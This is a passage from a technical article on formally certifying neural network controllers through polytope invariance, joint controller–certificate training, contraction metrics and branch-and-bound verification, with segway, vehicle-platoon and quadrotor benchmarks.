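Its area is 3, and it is invariant under the same controller. It is the original square without the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1), near which the system was moving outward.

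Harapanahalli and Coogan extended the method to such sets in the polytope paper, first posted in 2024 and published in the proceedings of a June 2026 conference on learning and control. They describe a polytope by lower and upper limits on each entry of Hx, where H is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and m can be larger than n. For the hexagon, the rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

The method then treats y = Hx as the state of a larger system, called the lifted system. In the example, y has three coordinates, and the limits on them form the cube [−1, 1]³. Every state x of the original system gives a y with y₃ = y₁ + y₂, so these points lie on a plane through the cube. The part of the plane inside the cube is the hexagon. This represents the polytope as a slice of a box, and the embedding system can work with boxes.

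To define how y moves, one has to recover x from it. This is the job of a left inverse, a matrix H⁺ with H⁺H = I. The lifted system is

y' = H f(H⁺y, N(H⁺y), w).

Every left inverse returns the same x on the plane, so the lifted system moves exactly as the original does there, and a trajectory that starts on the plane stays on it. Different left inverses give different motions off the plane, but no state of the real system lies there.

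### Refining the faces

Applying the sign condition directly to the cube would be wasteful, since most of each face is off the plane. On the face y₁ = −1, the other two coordinates range from −1 to 1, but points on the plane must also satisfy y₂ = y₃ + 1. Since y₃ ≥ −1, y₂ can't be negative, and since y₂ ≤ 1, y₃ can't be positive. The face therefore shrinks to y₂ in [0, 1] and y₃ in [−1, 0]. Physically, a state of the hexagon at the left-hand position limit is never moving left.

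The refinement operator does this in general. Each linear equation that holds on the subspace can be solved for any coordinate that appears in it. The operator uses the ranges of the other coordinates to bound that one, and keeps only the overlap with its previous range. It never removes a point of the face that lies in the subspace. Harapanahalli and Coogan took the idea from Kai Shen and Joseph Scott (2017), who used redundant equations to tighten reachable sets. The 2024 version goes through m − n independent equations one at a time. The 2026 version also allows additional equations, which can tighten the ranges further when m − n is greater than 1.

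In the example, refinement decides whether the proof works. The usual choice of left inverse is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, which gives

y₁' = (−y₁ + 2y₂ + y₃)/3.

The lower bound on this speed over the whole face y₁ = −1 is (1 − 2 − 1)/3 = −2/3, so the test fails. Over the refined face, the bound is (1 + 0 − 1)/3 = 0, so this face passes.

Theorem 7 of the 2026 paper states that the polytope is robustly forward invariant if the refined bounds satisfy the sign condition on all 2m faces. The proof follows the one for boxes, because each refined face contains every state of the original system on that face, and those states can't leave the plane. If H is square, H⁺ is its inverse, there is nothing to refine, and the result reduces to Theorem 2.

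### The choice of left inverse

Refinement doesn't remove all the impossible points. On the face y₃ = −1, it leaves y₁ and y₂ anywhere between −1 and 0. The resulting box includes y₁ = y₂ = 0, although on the plane they have to add up to −1. With the pseudoinverse, the third coordinate moves at

y₃' = −2(y₁ + y₂ + 2y₃)/3,

and the impossible point gives a lower bound of 4/3. For every state that is actually on this face, the speed is 2.

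A different left inverse can avoid this loss. If it recovers the state as x₁ = y₁ and x₂ = y₃ − y₁, then y₃' = −2y₃, which is 2 on the face. However, the second coordinate now follows y₂' = y₁ − 3y₃. On its lower face, the lower bound on y₂' drops to 0, while the true minimum is 1.

The table compares the proven lower bounds for five left inverses. The upper faces are mirror images, so they add no further information.

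| Recovered state | Face x₁ = −1 | Face x₂ = −1 | Face x₁ + x₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True minimum speed | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Pseudoinverse | 0 | 1 | 4/3 |
| x₁ = y₁, x₂ = y₃ − y₁ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| x₁ = y₁, x₂ = y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ = y₃ − y₂, x₂ = y₂ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ = y₁, x₂ = y₁ + 2y₂ − y₃ | −1 | −2 | −2 |

The first four certify the hexagon, and one of them computes every speed exactly. The last fails on all three faces, although the system, controller and set are the same.

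Once there is a disturbance, the choice matters even among the left inverses that succeed. Suppose an unknown force of up to ε acts on the mass. It lowers the bounds in the second and third columns by ε and doesn't affect the first. The hexagon is invariant for every ε up to 1, and both the pseudoinverse and the exact choice prove this. The two left inverses with a 0 in the second or third column can't prove invariance for any ε above 0.

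In two dimensions, one can find a good left inverse by hand. In general, one must choose n(m − n) numbers, because every left inverse has the form H⁺ = H† + ηNᵀ. Here H† is the pseudoinverse, the columns of N are a basis for the vectors orthogonal to the subspace, and η is any n × (m − n) matrix. Harapanahalli and Coogan call the choice "empirically crucial", and their training algorithm adjusts η together with the network's weights.

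## Training a controller together with its certificate

When a finished network fails the sign condition, the engineer can't tell whether the controller is bad or the bounds are too loose. Harapanahalli and Coogan therefore made the test part of training. Training changes a network's weights in small steps to reduce a number called the loss, and this requires the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. Software can also differentiate the embedding system's edge speeds with respect to the weights, because CROWN and the interval bounds on the physics consist of differentiable arithmetic. An optimiser can then calculate which weight changes would make the edge speed on a failing face point inward.

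Joint training only helps someone who is free to change the controller. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026), which looks for invariant sets of AI-controlled systems, points out that joint training keeps adjusting the controller along with its certificate. A regulator who has to approve a controller as delivered still needs the methods for networks that are already trained.

### The penalty and the stopping rule

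The designer first chooses a polytope, by fixing H and the limits on Hx, and the bounds on the disturbance. As before, aᵢ' and bᵢ' are the computed speeds of the lower and upper edges, now in the lifted system. The loss is

L = L_data + λ Σᵢ [ReLU(ε − aᵢ') + ReLU(ε + bᵢ')].

L_data measures how well the network performs its main task, such as imitating an existing controller. The penalty has weight λ, and ε is a small safety margin. With ε = 0.1, a lower edge that moves outward at 0.3 adds 0.4 to the sum, and one that moves inward at 0.25 adds nothing. Once every edge meets the margin, training reduces only L_data. If that pushes an edge back below the margin, the penalty returns, so large values of λ work well in practice.

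Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the left inverse H⁺ from the current η, which starts at zero.
2. Compute the edge speeds for the current network.
3. Change the weights and η together by one optimiser step.
4. Stop if the sign condition holds, and otherwise start again.

Harapanahalli and Coogan would have preferred to impose the sign condition as a hard constraint, but the usual training methods for networks can't enforce one. They use the penalty to guide training instead, "with the hope" that it will reach a network that satisfies the condition. The proof comes from checking the condition for the weights and η that the algorithm returns. If training never reaches a network that satisfies it, there is no certificate, though a suitable controller may still exist.

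A network can also pass while the penalty is above zero. In the hexagon from the previous section, the lowest speed on the face x₁ = −1 is 0 under any controller, and the same holds on the opposite face. So the penalty can't fall below 2ε, even though the hexagon is invariant.

### The segway test

A segway falls over without control. Its model has three states (tilt angle, forward speed and tilt rate) and 11 parameters. Harapanahalli and Coogan allowed each parameter to be wrong by up to 2%, independently of the others. To keep the bounds tight, they split each parameter's range in half, which gives 2,048 combinations, and took the worst result for each face. With six faces, this required 12,288 bounds per training step. A graphics processor completed each step in about 0.02 seconds.

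They took the test from *FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022), the only earlier work they knew of that both trains and certifies robustly invariant sets for neural network controllers. *FI-ODE* uses a Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx and certifies the ellipsoid where V is at most 0.15. The ellipsoid is invariant if V does not increase at any point on its boundary. Training adjusts P along with the network, so the ellipsoid changes shape as the controller learns.

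Verification follows training. The method lays a grid over the state space, keeps the grid points near the boundary, and runs CROWN on a small box around each. Together the boxes cover the whole boundary, so the result is a proof for every point on it.

One of the partial versions that Huang and colleagues tested produced a controller with an invariance certificate for the exact parameters, but the controller was not robust to small changes in them. All 1,000 simulated runs stayed in the set with the exact parameters, but only 68.9% stayed when an adversary could change each parameter by up to 2%. The full method kept all 1,000 inside and obtained the robust certificate.

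Harapanahalli and Coogan trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller designed for the linearised system. They took the directions of the polytope's faces from the linearised closed loop, as in the two-vehicle test, and fixed the polytope's size by hand. The sign condition held after 595 steps.

| | Polytope training | FI-ODE |
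|---|---|---|
| Setup (compiling the code) | 139 s | not listed |
| Training | 11.4 s | 139 s |
| Verification | part of training | 2,619 s |
| Total | 150.4 s | 2,758 s |
| Certified volume | 0.00152 | 0.158 |

The polytope method was about 18 times faster than FI-ODE, and nearly all of the difference comes from FI-ODE's separate verification. However, the polytope method's certified set was about a hundred times smaller, or on average 4.7 times narrower in each of the three directions. This is a serious drawback, and it means the two runtimes are for different tasks.

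Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect that the volume is small because they fixed the polytope's shape in advance, while FI-ODE could reshape its ellipsoid through P. They plan to include the polytope in the optimisation. Their explanation is plausible, but the way each method computes its bounds could also be a cause. FI-ODE bounds the motion over many small boxes, where CROWN is tight, while the polytope method bounds each face in one piece. Checking larger copies of the same polytope with small boxes would help to distinguish the two causes.

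The maximal controlled invariant set would be a better benchmark than either volume, since neither shows how large a certified set could be. This set contains every state from which some allowed control can satisfy the constraints forever. In *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026) approximate it from inside and outside when a neural network corrects the physical model. They list interval analysis among the existing approaches that are often conservative or require extra assumptions.

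### From 4 to 28 vehicles

The second test measured how training time grows with the number of states. A platoon of N vehicles moves along a line, each with a position p and a velocity v. Each vehicle's acceleration is 10 tanh(u/10), with an error of up to 10%. All vehicles use the same network, which has three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Every third vehicle is a leader that measures its own position and velocity and compares them with those of the nearest leaders. The other vehicles measure only the differences from their immediate neighbours.

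The polytope limits the first vehicle to |p| ≤ 0.1, |v| ≤ 0.1 and |p + v| ≤ 0.08. The limits are three times as wide for the second vehicle and nine times as wide for the third, and then the pattern repeats. Each vehicle's limits form the same hexagon as before, with slightly more cut off its corners. The position faces therefore satisfy the invariance condition under any controller, and training only has to enforce it on the other faces. This test didn't use L_data, so the network learned only to keep the polytope invariant.

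| Vehicles | States | Lifted states | Setup | Training | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 35.8 s | 6.9 s | 724 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 64.4 s | 57.7 s | 725 |
| 16 | 32 | 48 | 128 s | 170 s | 807 |
| 22 | 44 | 66 | 264 s | 408 s | 890 |
| 28 | 56 | 84 | 478 s | 1,040 s | 1,267 |

With seven times as many states, setup took 13 times as long and training 150 times as long. The time per step grew somewhat faster than the square of the number of states. The size of a grid grows far faster. With ten points along each axis, a grid has 1,000 points for the segway and 10⁵⁶ for the longest platoon, so FI-ODE's grid-based verification would be infeasible at this size.

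The platoon is a favourable case, though, because the vehicles are identical, each responds to only a few others, and the shared network has six inputs however long the platoon gets. The result may not carry over to a machine with 56 dissimilar, tightly coupled states. The model also leaves out the spacing between vehicles, so the positions make sense only as deviations from each vehicle's assigned place.

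The platoon test is also the only one of the two in which η has any effect, because the segway's polytope has as many pairs of faces as states, which leaves only one possible left inverse. Harapanahalli and Coogan report no platoon run with η held fixed, so the benefit of training it remains unmeasured.

### Contraction, a different guarantee

Invariance doesn't help much with tasks such as flying along a planned path, where the vehicle has to stay close to a moving target. For such tasks, Coogan's group turned to contraction, the property that trajectories approach each other. With Alexander Davydov of Rice University, they trained a controller and a contraction certificate together in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026).

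Contraction doesn't imply invariance. In the system x' = 5 − x, the distance between any two trajectories shrinks as e^(−t), so the interval [−1, 1] is a contraction region. But every trajectory that starts in the interval leaves it and converges to 5.

In general, the ordinary distance between two trajectories may grow for a while even if they eventually converge. The method therefore also learns a way of measuring distance. A matrix M(x), called a metric, gives a small displacement v at the state x the length √(vᵀMv). Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the closed-loop motion with respect to the state, and let M' be the rate at which M changes along the motion. A set X is a contraction region with rate c > 0 if the matrix

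S = MJ + JᵀM + M' + 2cM

has no positive eigenvalue at any state in X. The distance between two trajectories then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct), as long as both of them, and the shortest path between them, stay inside X.

A second neural network produces a matrix Θ(x), from which the method builds M = ΘᵀΘ + aI, where a is a positive constant and I the identity matrix. The task is then to bound S over all of X, and the way one writes the formula matters, as it did for (x₁ + x₂)². Harapanahalli and colleagues bound a different matrix,

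G = a(J + cI) + Θᵀ[Θ' + Θ(J + cI)].

G isn't symmetric, but G + Gᵀ equals S, so the two give the same answer at any single state. Over a region, interval arithmetic gives tighter bounds for G. In the paper's example with one state and a = 0, the ranges are [0.5, 1] for Θ, [−2, −1.5] for Θ' and [−1, 1] for J, with c = 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives [−5.75, 1.5] for S and [−5, 0] for 2G. Contraction requires an upper bound of at most 0, so it can be proved here only with G. The bound for S is looser because the formula multiplies by Θ separately in each term, so the upper bound uses Θ = 1 in some terms and Θ = 0.5 in others.

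The result is an n × n matrix in which every entry is an interval. A theorem that Jiří Rohn published in 1994 shows that the largest possible eigenvalue of this interval matrix's symmetric part can be found exactly by checking 2ⁿ matrices, one for each way of assigning a plus or minus sign to the n states. For n = 10, that is 1,024 matrices, while trying every combination of lower and upper ends would mean checking 2¹⁰⁰, or more than 10³⁰.

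The loss adds the amount by which this eigenvalue exceeds 0 to the amount by which M exceeds a chosen upper limit. When the loss reaches zero, X is a certified contraction region, and no separate check is needed. The method uses CROWN and the interval tools in immrax, but no embedding system or sign condition. The sign condition needs two bounds for each lifted state, while the number of corner matrices in this method doubles with every added state. The longest platoon, with 56 states, would require about 7 × 10¹⁶ corner matrices.

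### The quadrotor test

Harapanahalli and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor with ten states: three for position, three for velocity, and one each for thrust, roll, pitch and yaw. The controller sets the rates of change of the thrust and the three angles. The region X allows positions up to 10 from the origin along each axis, velocities up to 5, thrust within a third of its hovering value, roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees, and yaw up to 90 degrees.

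They began with a region a hundredth of this size and enlarged it each time the loss reached zero. At each size they split the region into 100 pieces by roll and pitch to tighten the bounds. Training took 10,479 steps and 644 seconds on a desktop computer, including 62 seconds to compile the code.

To follow a planned trajectory x*(t) with planned inputs u*(t), the quadrotor applies

u = N(x) − N(x*(t)) + u*(t),

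which takes two evaluations of the network. Earlier methods based on contraction had to search for a shortest path under the metric while the machine was running. The simpler formula requires the inputs to enter the equations linearly and leave the metric unchanged. For the quadrotor, it is enough that M doesn't depend on the four states that the controller changes directly.

In simulation, the quadrotor hovered and followed a figure of eight, a helix and a knot from random starting states throughout X. Some trajectories left X, then came back and settled on the planned path. The theorem doesn't cover this behaviour, since nobody has proved that X is invariant. Harapanahalli and colleagues suggest that training against overestimated bounds may make the controller more robust than they can prove.

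The proven guarantee is much narrower than the size of X suggests. It requires that a tube around the planned trajectory, measured with the learned metric, fit inside X. Such tubes are hard to compute, so the paper offers a simpler condition. If an ordinary ball of radius r around every planned state fits inside X, the guarantee covers starting states within r/√50 of the plan. The roll limit is 0.39 radians, so r is less than 0.39 and the covered distance is less than 0.056. If position is in metres and only the starting position differs from the plan, that distance is under 6 centimetres, in a region 20 metres across. The exact tube condition may cover considerably more starting states.

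The guaranteed convergence is also slow. With c = 0.1, the bound on the ordinary distance starts at seven times the initial distance and takes about 20 seconds to fall below the initial distance. The model has no disturbance and no input limits, although real motors can change thrust only at a limited rate. Harapanahalli and colleagues name forward invariance and bounded inputs as future work.

### Learned Lyapunov functions and branch and bound

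Other groups certify invariance by training a neural network to serve as the Lyapunov function V. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to verify such a function with a successor to CROWN. For a discrete-time system, the verifier must show that for every state x in a chosen box, either V(x) is at least some level ρ, or the next state is still in the box and V has fallen by a fixed fraction. If it does, the part of the box where V is below ρ is invariant, and all trajectories from it converge to the equilibrium.

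The verifier computes a bound for the whole box. If the bound is too loose to decide, the verifier cuts the box in two and tries again on each half, a procedure called branch and bound. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The verifier also searches for counterexamples, so it can end with a proof, a refutation or, if time runs out, no answer.

Compared with the sign condition, branch and bound can certify sets with curved boundaries and can become less conservative by making more cuts. However, the number of pieces grows quickly with dimension, since cutting an n-dimensional box once along every axis produces 2ⁿ smaller boxes. The embedding system needs only one evaluation, but if that fails, the user has to change the set, the network or the bounds. The two approaches overlap somewhat, because splitting the segway's parameters and the quadrotor's angles is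 a simple form of branching with the cuts fixed in advance.

Li and colleagues also verify contraction, but only on a set they have already proved invariant with a Lyapunov function. Their method includes the invariance proof that the quadrotor test lacks, but it is for discrete time.

They recommend training on the verifier's bounds too. Their loss penalises each piece of the box where the bound fails, and training splits the pieces where it keeps failing. The older practice is to search for counterexamples and add them to the training data, which can produce a network that is hard to verify even if it behaves well. On a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions, verification was five times faster for the network trained on the bounds than for the one trained on counterexamples.
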